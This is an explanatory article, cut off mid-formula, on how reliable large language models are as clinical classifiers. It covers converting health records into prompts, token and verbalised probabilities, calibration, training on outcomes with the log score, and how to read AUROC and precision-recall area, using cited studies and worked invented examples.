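# Reliability of LLM classifiers in high-stakes clinical decisions: probabilities, explanations, AUROC and kappa

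## What a language model is asked to do when it classifies a patient

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Most people know LLMs as chatbots, but researchers and hospitals are also testing them as classifiers, which sort patients into classes fixed in advance. The classes might be likely or unlikely to die in hospital, sepsis or no sepsis, or five levels of urgency on arrival at an emergency department. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), in many high-value settings clinical decision support with LLMs amounts to picking one diagnostic category from a known set.

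Medicine had tools for classifying patients long before LLMs. The Framingham risk score, for example, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) estimate in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for such prediction models, that thousands of new ones appear each year. Statisticians build these models by fitting them to data from patients whose outcomes are already known. An LLM can give an answer about a patient without such fitting, which makes it quick to try but leaves it unclear how much to trust the answer.

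### From record to prompt

An electronic health record consists largely of codes, laboratory values, drug orders and timestamps, along with free-text notes. The LLMs discussed here take text as input, so a program first has to convert the record into text. The prompt is that text plus an instruction or question.

Research groups do the conversion in different ways. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, filled in a fixed template that described a hospitalised patient by age, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and other measurements, about two dozen in all. Markus and Seinen, in *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*, worked with Dutch general-practice records and listed only age, sex and whichever of 47 conditions and prescriptions appeared in the past year's record, so a patient might be described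 only as a 46-year-old man with asthma, breathlessness and a steroid prescription. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, used JSON, a format of labelled fields. Their example is an invented 67-year-old man who arrives by ambulance, short of breath, with a pulse of 118, an oxygen saturation of 91% and a blood pressure of 96/58. The question below his data is whether the visit will end in admission.

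These choices affect the result. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) described every event in a patient's history in words, with its value and the time since the previous event. When they replaced the descriptions with meaningless identifiers, predictions got substantially worse on all four of their tasks. Deleting the numerical values also made predictions worse, while deleting the elapsed times made little difference. Someone must also decide where the record stops. For predictions made 24 hours after admission, Lee and colleagues removed the diagnoses that coders add at discharge, because clinicians would not have had them yet.

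### From prompt to answer

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A chatbot picks one token, appends it and repeats the calculation until it has a reply. A classifier can stop after the first. Gao and colleagues asked whether the patient had a given diagnosis, offered "A. Yes" and "B. No", and compared the scores of the two letters. If A has a logit of 2.0 and B a logit of 0.6, the softmax function converts them into shares that add up to one:

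exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(0.6)) = 7.39 / 9.21 = 0.80

The same calculation works for any number of options. The 0.80 measures how strongly the model favours one letter over another to continue the text. Gao and colleagues stress that this is not yet the patient's chance of having the disease.

Many LLMs do not give access to their scores, as *From Many to Meaningful* (2026) notes. Researchers can instead let the model write its answer and use software to extract it. Markus and Seinen, for example, asked for one short sentence of reasoning and a probability between 0.00 and 1.00. Written answers sometimes fail to fit the format. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) ran 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department through seven LLMs and had to discard between 2.1% and 9.6% of the cases, depending on the model. Some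 answers named clinics that did not exist. In *ClinicRealm*, a benchmark of 31 models, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept such failures and assigned each a probability of 0.5. This policy is fairer, since a hospital must still care for the patient when the model's answer is unusable.

### With and without local training

A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and the patient's details, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt also includes a handful of earlier patients with their outcomes, without changing the model. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's internal weights using data from many patients with known outcomes.

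The natural alternative to all three is a supervised baseline, meaning a conventional model trained on local patients whose outcomes are known. Examples include logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones (XGBoost is the usual software). Such a baseline is fast, takes little compute, and is fitted directly to observed outcomes, whereas an LLM that is only prompted is not.

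Gupta and colleagues compared the approaches on predicting death in hospital, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5. Mistral-7B, a small LLM, reached 0.627 zero-shot and 0.786 after fine-tuning to produce the right answer token. XGBoost reached 0.868. The same LLM reached 0.932 after further training on unlabelled records, followed by fine-tuning with a dedicated output for the risk. XGBoost received only counts of codes and no laboratory values, which put it at some disadvantage.

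Adding examples to the prompt can help a good deal. On the MIMIC-IV mortality task of Zhu and colleagues, it raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.762 to 0.860. That is higher than every conventional model trained on only ten patients (0.800 at best) but well below the best one trained on the full dataset (0.943). Zhu and colleagues still label the 0.860 result "zero-shot", so it is worth checking whether other results with that label also used examples.

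Most comparisons on coded records favour the trained model. Markus and Seinen found that logistic regression predicted dementia within five years with an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.742 for a zero-shot LLM. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) reports that zero-shot LLMs did far worse than every trained model it tested. On free text, however, a zero-shot LLM can do better than a trained model. Zhu and colleagues found that the zero-shot LLM DeepSeek-R1 predicted death from the notes of a patient's first 24 hours in hospital with an AUROC of 0.908, against 0.880 for GatorTron, an older kind of language model that they had fine-tuned for the task.

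### Diagnosis, prognosis and imitation

An evaluator scores a classifier by comparing each of its answers with a reference label. What the label records depends on the question.

Diagnosis concerns the patient's present state, and its reference label is a test result or a considered clinical judgement. For example, Gao and colleagues used physicians' chart reviews of 660 patients as the reference. Labels taken from routine records are less reliable. If a hospital's data count every patient without a positive test as healthy, a "healthy" label may mean only that the patient was never tested, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) describes. *Bias in medical AI* points out that a recorded diagnosis can also be one clinician's subjective decision.

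Prognosis concerns a future event, such as death before discharge, and the reference label is what happened. Death is a reliable label, but the text given to the model may have been written after the outcome was known. When Zhu and colleagues also had LLMs classify patients as dead or alive from discharge summaries, the best AUROC rose to 0.979, but doctors write these summaries after the patient has died or gone home. Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "deceased" but still call the task document classification, because traces of the outcome remain in the text. Clinicians' behaviour can also leak information, though less obviously. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, models that saw only data clinicians had initiated performed nearly as well as models with the fuller record, which suggests that much of the signal was the doctors' existing suspicion.

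In an imitation task, the reference label is a clinician's decision. Nedos and colleagues scored each LLM by how often it gave the same urgency level as the emergency physician. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the physicians' decisions, including their mistakes.

Predicting hospital admission is partly prognosis and partly imitation of doctors. Admission is still in the future at triage, but a doctor decides it, and local habits and free beds affect the decision. This may be why MedJev, the LLM that Lee and colleagues tested without task-specific training, did relatively worse on it. In predicting admission from triage data, XGBoost trained on at most 1,000 local visits scored 0.809 and MedJev scored 0.745. In predicting death in hospital, MedJev scored 0.926 and XGBoost 0.902, a difference that chance could explain. The mortality comparison slightly favours the LLM because only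 about 2% of admissions ended in death, so a random thousand would give XGBoost only about twenty deaths to learn from. MedJev had also already been trained on clinical notes from the same hospital.

How well a model appears to classify the same patients can depend on the label it is compared with. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on the triage notes of 236 patients at a Hong Kong hospital. With a plain prompt, the model matched the consensus of senior nurses on the five-level scale in only 54% of cases. Wong and Wong then checked the outcomes of 226 of the patients. The model had put 122 of the 130 patients with serious outcomes in the three most urgent categories, while the nurses on duty had put 117 there. It had also put 30 of the 96 mild cases in those categories, compared with the nurses'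 18. The model therefore missed slightly fewer serious cases than the nurses on duty but raised more false alarms, despite agreeing poorly with the expert consensus. The outcome label still depends partly on clinicians' decisions, because admission alone was enough for a case to count as serious.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 patients enter a hospital, that 100 of them will die there, and that a classifier flags 170 as high risk. The cohort is invented. Crossing the classifier's answer with the reference label gives the two-by-two table:

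| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the event, here 100 of 1,000 (10%). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the classifier flags, 80 of 100 (80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, 810 of 900 (90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the event, 80 of 170 (47%). Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, 890 of 1,000 (89%). Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a rule that flagged nobody would score 90%.

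Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 20 of the 1,000 patients die, the classifier flags 16 of them and 98 patients who survive, so 14% of flagged patients die. Prevalence varies by more than this between real tasks. In Lee and colleagues' data, 2.2% of hospital admissions ended in death and 37.2% of emergency visits ended in admission.

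A decision is high-stakes when errors cause serious harm, when one kind of error is much more harmful than the other, and when there is little time to catch them. Triage has all of these features. The Hong Kong guidelines set a target of 10 minutes to treatment for the second category, 30 for the third and 120 for the fourth. At the hospital Wong and Wong studied, patients in the third category typically waited about 32 minutes in 2024, and those in the fourth and fifth about 240. A patient who belongs in the third category but is placed in the fourth can therefore wait over three hours longer.

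Wong and Wong gave a weight of 2 to an urgent case sent to the non-urgent queue, 5 to a life-threatening case sent there, and 1 to a mild case ranked too high. No life-threatening cases went to the non-urgent queue. The nurses on duty sent 13 urgent cases there and ranked 18 mild ones too high, for a weighted total of 44. The plainly prompted LLM sent 8 urgent cases there and ranked 30 mild ones too high, for a total of 46. The nurses therefore did slightly better, but the LLM would have done better if a missed urgent case counted for more than 2.4 mild ones. How much a missed case should count is a clinical and ethical judgement that can't be derived from the data.

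A two-by-two table describes one classifier at one cut-off, on one set of patients, against one label. Anyone who wants to rely on the output in care needs to know more, and success on one point does not carry over to the next. MedJev ranked patients very well by their risk of death, yet its average predicted risk was 31% in a group where 2.6% died. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, likewise treat calibration, robustness and the faithfulness of explanations as separate properties that developers have to test separately. For an LLM classifier the questions are these:

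- Does it give higher probabilities to patients who have the event than to patients who do not?
- Among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, do about 20% have the event?
- Does acting on its output do more good than treating everyone alike?
- How far does it agree with clinicians, beyond what chance would produce?
- Does the same patient get the same answer when nothing clinically relevant has changed?
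- Are the reasons it gives the ones that in fact produced the answer?

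## Where the model's probability comes from

Most of these questions assume that the classifier gives a probability. A supervised baseline always does, but an LLM produces text, and software can get a number from the model in several ways. These numbers differ in quality and in what they are probabilities of.

### Risk of the event and confidence in the answer

The event probability is the estimated chance that the patient has or will have the event, such as death in hospital. Answer confidence is the estimated chance that the model's own answer is correct. Suppose an LLM answers "will survive" with 90% confidence. Subtracting this from 100% sometimes gives the correct risk of death. On a yes-or-no question, "will survive" is wrong exactly when the patient dies, so if 90% of the patients who get this answer at this confidence survive, the risk among them is 10%.

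The 90% has to hold for that answer by itself, but the usual check on answer confidence pools all the answers. In the invented cohort of 1,000 patients from the previous section, the classifier flagged 170 and was right about 890. Suppose a flag means "will die" and the model attaches 89% confidence to every answer. Its confidence is exactly right by the pooled check, since 89% of its answers are correct. For each unflagged patient, 89% confidence in survival implies an 11% risk of death, but only 20 of those 830 patients died, or 2.4%. Each flagged patient gets a risk of 89%, but 80 of the 170 died, or 47%. A hospital that used these risks would overestimate the danger in both groups.

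With more than two classes, subtracting the model's confidence from 1 doesn't give the probability of each remaining class. If a model is 60% confident that a patient belongs in the third of five urgency levels, the other 40% could be mostly on the second level or mostly on the fourth. Those two cases call for different care, so the hospital needs a probability for every level.

The two quantities also change differently as a model improves. An exam question has a settled answer, so a model that knows more medicine should become more confident. A patient's 30% risk of death may reflect uncertainty that no model could remove from the same record. Even the best possible model would predict survival for such patients and be wrong three times in ten. Much of the research on LLM confidence in medicine uses exam questions, and its results apply only partly to patients. For example, MedJev overstated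 the risk of death in hospital about twelvefold, although its answer confidence was off by only 3 to 6 percentage points on average in Lee and colleagues' exam-style tests.

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of answer confidence. Before the model reasons, confidence is the estimated chance that it will solve the question, and afterwards it is the estimated chance that the particular answer it gave is correct.

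### Asking the model for a number

The simplest source is the verbalised probability, which the model writes out when asked. It needs only text output, so it works with any chatbot. The quantity the model reports depends on the wording of the prompt. A sample prompt in *CLSGen* (2026) asks for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the patient will die within a set number of days, which is an event probability. Asking the model to rate "your confidence in your answer" produces answer confidence instead.

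Verbalised probabilities cluster on round numbers. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to estimate the risk of death for 3,228 intensive-care patients. With reasoning switched off, seven values covered 75% of its estimates, and the most common value alone covered 37%. Nearly 1,200 patients therefore had the same estimate, so a doctor could not use it to decide which of them to see first. The probabilities of the model's answer tokens took 1,375 distinct values for the same patients.

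Stated probabilities also tend to be too high. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave 1,373 exam-style questions to GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, with reasoning on. The model stated a probability of at least 0.9 for 93% of its answers, including 180 of the 237 that were wrong. When it stated a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, only 41% of its answers were right. The test was deliberately difficult, since 277 of the questions had no correct medical option and the right response was "none of the above" or "I don't know". The probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A random correct answer had a higher stated probability than a random wrong one 80% of the time, an AUROC of 0.80.

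*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers one explanation for why stated confidence is a weak guide to correctness. Four models without reasoning answered general multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they chose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The ratings predicted this choice clearly better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. After Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could explain, the remainder still predicted the choice but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On this account, a stated confidence of 90 mostly indicates how likely the model is to give its answer rather than withhold it. The questions were not clinical, but nothing in the study's design suggests that the result would differ in medicine.

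### Reading the answer token

The token probability comes from the logits of the answer tokens, such as the 2.0 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no" that gave 0.80 in the previous section. The full formula includes a temperature T, which divides every logit first:

p(i) = exp(logit(i) / T) / sum over all options j of exp(logit(j) / T)

At T = 1 the result is 0.80, at T = 2 it is 0.67, and at T = 0.5 it is 0.94, so a higher temperature makes the model's probabilities less extreme. With two options and the same T for every patient, the order of the patients never changes, so temperature can reduce overconfidence but can't improve a poor ranking. MedJev applies two temperatures in succession, 1.07 and 1.0748, which together would lower the 0.80 to 0.77.

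In practice, models assign some probability to tokens that are not answer options. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares ordinary LLMs with a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, lists the steps needed to handle these tokens: match tokens to answers, discard the rest and rescale. Suppose the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.30, "yes" with 0.10, "No" with 0.35 and "The" with 0.25. Adding the two spellings of yes and dropping "The" gives 0.40 / 0.75, or 53% for yes. Counting only the capitalised answers would give 0.30 / 0.65, or 46%. Researchers who report token probabilities should state which rule they used.

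A more serious problem is that a model can favour an option whatever the patient's data are. When Gao and colleagues took probabilities from the answer letters for 660 hospital patients, every probability fell between 0.323 and 0.337. The models gave every patient about a one-in-three chance of sepsis, of arrhythmia and of heart failure, although 43%, 16% and 11% of the patients had these conditions. The average AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and verbalised probabilities did hardly better at 0.51. The LLM's internal representation of the same text still contained useful information, because XGBoost trained on it predicted sepsis nearly as well as XGBoost trained on the raw data.

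In *ViSTA*, another group, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), found a similar problem in a newer model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters. They showed it charts of patients' first 24 hours in intensive care and read the probabilities of the tokens "1" for death and "0" for survival. Predicted and observed death rates differed by 73 percentage points on average. They suggest that answer preferences may be a cause. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which a substantial fraction of the answers changed when researchers swapped the descriptions attached to the option names.

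A hospital can check whether the model favors an option letter by asking each question twice with the letters exchanged. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 when it is option A and 0.50 when it is option B. The log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), are 1.39 and 0. Their average, 0.69, converts back to a probability of 0.67. If the bias toward A adds the same amount to the log-odds of whichever answer is option A, averaging removes it. This method requires a second run per patient and does not correct a bias toward the word "yes" itself.

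Token probabilities nevertheless do better than verbalised ones in most direct comparisons. *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) tested six open models on five datasets, with every question reduced to two options. Four datasets contained medical exam questions, and the fifth contained hospital notes from 200 patients, with questions about matters such as marital status and smoking. Token probabilities had the higher AUROC in all but one combination of model and dataset, and the gap was wider for small models. Models sometimes gave an answer and then stated a probability below 50% for it, which implies that the other option was more likely. Both kinds of probability were often extreme even when the answer was wrong.

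*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) reports a larger gap. Nine models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, the AUROC for predicting whether an answer was right was 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence (0.51 to 0.70 in the results table) and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. GPT-4o was the best on both. It correctly answered 98% of the questions above the best cut-off for its token probability and 66% of those below, compared with 95% and 79% for its stated confidence. On exam questions from mainland China, the AUROC for token probability fell to 0.56 and 0.59 for the two weakest models.

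These two studies are good evidence that token probabilities were the better guide to answer confidence in 2024 models, but weak evidence about patients' risks, because none of their questions were about what would happen to a patient. Probabilities that rank answers better can also still be too high or too low. *JEV versus LLMs* notes that the average error in GPT-4's probabilities on a general knowledge test rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

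The other obstacle is getting access to token probabilities. Both studies left out Claude and Gemini, whose interfaces did not return them in 2024. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho requested GPT-6 Sol's token probabilities through OpenAI's interface only with reasoning switched off, and they received incomplete data. Kumaran writes that verbalised confidence is the only measure available for many widely deployed models. A hospital that wants token probabilities will usually have to run an open model itself.

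Token probabilities, where available, can also refine a verbalised number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model start its confidence with "0." and then reads the probabilities of all ten possible next digits. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.1, 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the result is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.87. This breaks many of the ties that a single printed digit would cause.

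### When the reasoning comes before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, which makes the token probability mostly useless. Jang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b predict death in hospital with and without reasoning first. The probability of its preferred answer ranged from 0.5 to 1 across patients when it answered immediately, but was at least 0.9998 for all 3,228 patients when it reasoned first.

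The model computes each token from all the text before it, including text it wrote itself. In 72% of cases the reasoning closed with an explicit verdict, such as a statement that the patient would probably die. After that sentence, the answer token is almost certain to match the verdict. Its probability then measures whether the answer fits the reasoning and gives almost no information about whether the reasoning was right. *The Cost of Reasoning* describes the same effect in models that read images. Its experiments also suggest that the effect occurs when the reasoning clearly leads to the answer without stating it word for word. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its researchers preregistered a comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence, then found that answers named in the reasoning biased it.

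In principle the uncertainty has only moved. The model could have written many different lines of reasoning about the same patient, and its overall probability of answering "will die" is an average over them:

P(die) = sum over all reasoning texts z of P(z) × P(die, given z)

The probability of the answer token after one text is a single term of this sum, and it is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Jang and colleagues show two of ten texts that gpt-oss-120b wrote about one patient. One cited only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while the other cited only signs of recovery and predicted survival. Detecting this disagreement requires running the model more than once.

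### Counting repeated answers

Sampling consistency estimates a probability by running the same prompt many times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and recording the share of runs that give each answer. If 3 of 10 runs predict death, the estimated probability of death is 0.3. The method doesn't require token probabilities and works with reasoning models, but each run adds to the cost.

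The share of runs predicting death is a coarse estimate when there are few runs, because ten runs can produce only eleven different values. If a model has a 10% chance of predicting death for a patient on each run, the chance that ten runs contain no such prediction is 35% (0.9^10). With thirty runs, it is 4%. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that the share of runs predicting death ranked patients better than a single verbalised probability only from about 30 runs onwards.

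Free-text answers make counting harder, because two differently worded diagnoses may be the same. In 2024, researchers tested two solutions with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They ran each open-ended patient scenario 15 times, and physicians graded the final answers. In the first method, GPT-4 counted how many answers agreed with the most common one. In the second, software converted each answer into a vector of numbers and measured how similar the vectors were. The vector method distinguished right from wrong diagnoses slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 for counting. But nearly all the vector scores were between 0.8 and 1.0, so they could not be used as probabilities without adjustment, while the counts were closer to the true rate of correct answers. Repeated sampling generally did better than token probabilities or stated confidence, though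 stated confidence did best for Llama 3's diagnoses.

More runs cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. As runs are added, the share that give a particular answer approaches the model's own tendency to give it, which may be far from the patient's risk. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* gives an early example. Over 100 runs, an LLM put the chance of pneumonia in a described patient at a median of 72%, and half of its estimates lay between 69% and 78%. The estimates agreed closely, but the reference range was 25% to 42%. The 553 clinicians did worse, with a median of 80%. Jang and colleagues found the problem on a larger scale. Shares from ten runs of another open model, Qwen3-14B, differed from observed death rates by 58 percentage points on average.

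### Training on outcomes

None of these three methods uses the outcomes of real patients. The fourth is to train the model to output probabilities, ideally using what happened to earlier patients. Records show whether a patient died, but not the true probability of death. If developers trained the model to write 100% for every patient who died and 0% for every survivor, it would learn to give extreme probabilities.

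A suitable reward avoids this. The log score pays log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the model's probability. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain record die. The average reward for giving them the probability p is then

0.2 × log p + 0.8 × log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the average reward is −0.50 at p = 0.2, −0.64 at p = 0.05 and −0.69 at p = 0.5. For any true rate q, the slope of the average reward is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is zero only at p = q, which is the maximum, so the model gets the highest average reward by giving the true rate. A reward of p for a death and 1 − p for a survival would average 0.8 − 0.6p in this example, and the model would maximize it by giving a risk of zero.

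Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, used the log score to train gpt-oss-120b. They took the notes of 702 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV, and cut each record at a random moment before discharge. Another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the earlier notes and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis or die, then answered them from the later notes. This produced 6,900 questions, 500 of which were used for testing. During training, gpt-oss-120b wrote four lines of reasoning for each question, each with a probability, and received the log score for each. The trained model still gives a verbalised probability, but one it learned from outcomes.

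| | Average log score (higher is better) | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 24.8% for every question | −0.589 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted only | −0.586 | 0.699 | 12.7 points |
| GPT-5, prompted only | −0.464 | 0.795 | 4.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained on outcomes | −0.459 | 0.799 | 4.0 points |

Without training, gpt-oss-120b ranked cases fairly well, but its probabilities scored barely better than giving every case the same 24.8%. After training, it did about as well as GPT-5, which had no such training. The difference between the two is too small to mean much on 500 questions.

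The size of the gain is uncertain for several reasons. Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software they used for the training. An LLM generated both the questions and the answers, so some labels may be wrong. Many questions are about what doctors will decide, such as whether to give the patient a transfusion. The questions also mix common and rare events, so a model can raise its AUROC by learning which events are common, without distinguishing patients any better. The study also has no supervised baseline.

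Other work compares outcome-trained LLMs with specialised models. Jang and colleagues trained a small LLM to write the case for survival and the case for death without giving a verdict, then took the risk from the probability of the answer token. Its AUROC on the MIMIC-III patients was 0.867, slightly above the 0.855 of the best specialised network. Gao, Shi and colleagues kept the LLM fixed and trained a small added component on 5,000 patients for each outcome. This reduced the 73-point gap in predicted death rates to between 3 and 7 points, depending on the version. The version with the higher AUROC for death reached 0.756, below the best specialised model's 0.802.

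The log score is best when predicted probabilities match the true rates among the training patients, so the mix of those patients affects the model's probabilities. Jang and colleagues first trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, although only 13% of the patients had died. In that mix, a patient with a real risk of 5% appears to have a risk of 26%. After this stage, predicted and observed rates differed by 21 percentage points on average. A second stage, which used the real proportion of deaths, reduced the difference to 3 points. That stage also changed other things, but the artificial mix probably explains part of the original error.

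Developers can also train a model on other material to give good probabilities and sell it ready-made. TypeSafe AI trained Jev, the model discussed in *JEV versus LLMs*, to make its probabilities match observed frequencies. In the tests of Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, Jev's probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than GPT-6 Sol's verbalised ones on exam questions, with an AUROC of 0.845 against 0.801. On difficult diagnostic cases, Jev's probabilities did much worse than GPT-6 Sol's, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.768. A hospital therefore can't assume that a vendor's results on one kind of question hold for its own.

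## Ranking patients by risk: what AUROC measures

The AUROC figures quoted so far measure discrimination, which is how often a model gives a higher probability to a patient who has the event than to one who does not. A doctor deciding which of several patients to see first needs a good ranking. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, it is easy to compute, but people can easily read too much into it.

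### Counting pairs

To compute AUROC, pair every patient who had the event with every patient who did not. A pair scores 1 if the patient with the event has the higher probability, 0 if that patient has the lower one, and ½ if the two are equal. AUROC is the average score:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (patients with the event × patients without it)

Six invented patients are enough to show the calculation.

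| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk of death | Rounded to tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| B | Survived | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| C | Died | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| D | Survived | 0.31 | 0.3 |
| E | Survived | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| F | Survived | 0.08 | 0.1 |

Two deaths and four survivors make eight pairs. A ranks above all four survivors. C ranks above D, E and F but below B. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

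After rounding, C ties with D and E, and each of those pairs scores ½ instead of 1. The total falls from 7 to 6, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. A tie can also raise AUROC, because a wrongly ordered pair then scores ½ instead of 0. Rounding therefore lowers AUROC only if the model had ordered more than half of the newly tied pairs correctly.

Verbalised probabilities produce many such ties. The LLM that Markus and Seinen tested, for example, often repeated similar values. Yes-or-no answers are the extreme case. The classifier from the first section, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, orders 72% of pairs correctly (0.8 × 0.9) and ties on 26%, for an AUROC of 0.85. A study puts an LLM at a disadvantage if it scores the LLM on yes-or-no answers but the supervised baseline on graded probabilities.

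### The curve and its uncertainty

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.72, the model flags only A, so sensitivity is ½ and the false positive rate is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.38 adds B and raises the false positive rate to ¼. At 0.34, the model also flags C and sensitivity reaches 1. The area under these steps is ½ × ¼ + 1 × ¾ = 0.875, the same as from counting pairs. Guessing produces a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it.

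*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* reports an example of moving along the curve. Lowering an XGBoost model's threshold from 50% to 10% increased the number of deaths it caught from 202 to 261 and the number of false alarms from 88 to 188. The AUROC was 0.945 at both thresholds because it covers all thresholds at once, so it doesn't help in choosing between these two.

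An AUROC from a test with few events is imprecise, however many patients took part. If 20 patients in the test died, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.05. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.90 measured on 20 deaths and 180 survivors has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.99. Raising the number of survivors to 1,980 hardly narrows it. With 200 deaths and 1,800 survivors, the interval is 0.87 to 0.93.

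Zhu and colleagues tested their models on 200 patients per dataset. On first-day notes, DeepSeek-R1's AUROC was 0.028 higher than GatorTron's, a difference based on 20 deaths. A single patient can shift the AUROC by about twice that much. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison somewhat more precise than two separate tests would, but the lead is still too small to settle which model ranks patients better, although Zhu and colleagues write that LLMs now "decisively outperform" the older kind of model on clinical notes.

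### Two things AUROC leaves out

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUROC was 0.91 (interval 0.89 to 0.93). Guidance often recommends more extensive surgery when the probability is at least 10%. If every probability were divided by 100, a woman with a 95% risk would get 0.95%, nobody would reach the threshold, and no woman with cancer would get the more extensive operation. The AUROC would still be 0.91, because the order of the patients would be the same.

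AUROC also does not account for how common the event is. The first section's classifier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, had a positive predictive value of 14% when 2% of patients died. If 20% of 1,000 patients die, it flags 160 of the 200 who die and 80 of the 800 who survive, so its positive predictive value is 67%. The ROC curve is the same in both cases because sensitivity depends only on the patients who die and specificity only on those who survive.

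### The dispute over rare events

Many researchers conclude that AUROC is the wrong measure when events are rare. *PHO-Agents*, a 2026 study of LLM agents that predict outcomes such as death and kidney injury, repeats the view that AUROC "can be overly optimistic for heavily imbalanced datasets". Researchers who share this view often prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) as the threshold falls.

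Average precision, a simple estimate of this area, is the mean of the positive predictive values at the rank of each patient with the event. Among the six patients, A ranks first (1/1) and C ranks third (2/3), so average precision is 0.83. If each survivor were replaced by ten identical copies, the AUROC would still be 0.875, but C would rank twelfth (2/12) and average precision would fall to 0.58. Random ranking gives an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, whereas its expected AUROC is 0.5.

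*In-hospital mortality among patients with congenital heart disease undergoing noncardiac procedures* shows why people want precision-recall area as well as AUROC. Its best model had an AUROC of 0.938 and a precision-recall area of 0.257 on 2,928 patients, 43 of whom died. Only 33% of the patients it predicted would die did. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* makes a moderate case for reporting both numbers, since AUROC does not measure precision among the top-ranked patients. But a precision-recall area of 0.257 is also easy to misread, because it is about 17 times what random ranking would score here. The patients predicted to die had 22 times the average death rate.

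McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that the two measures differ in how they weight errors:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

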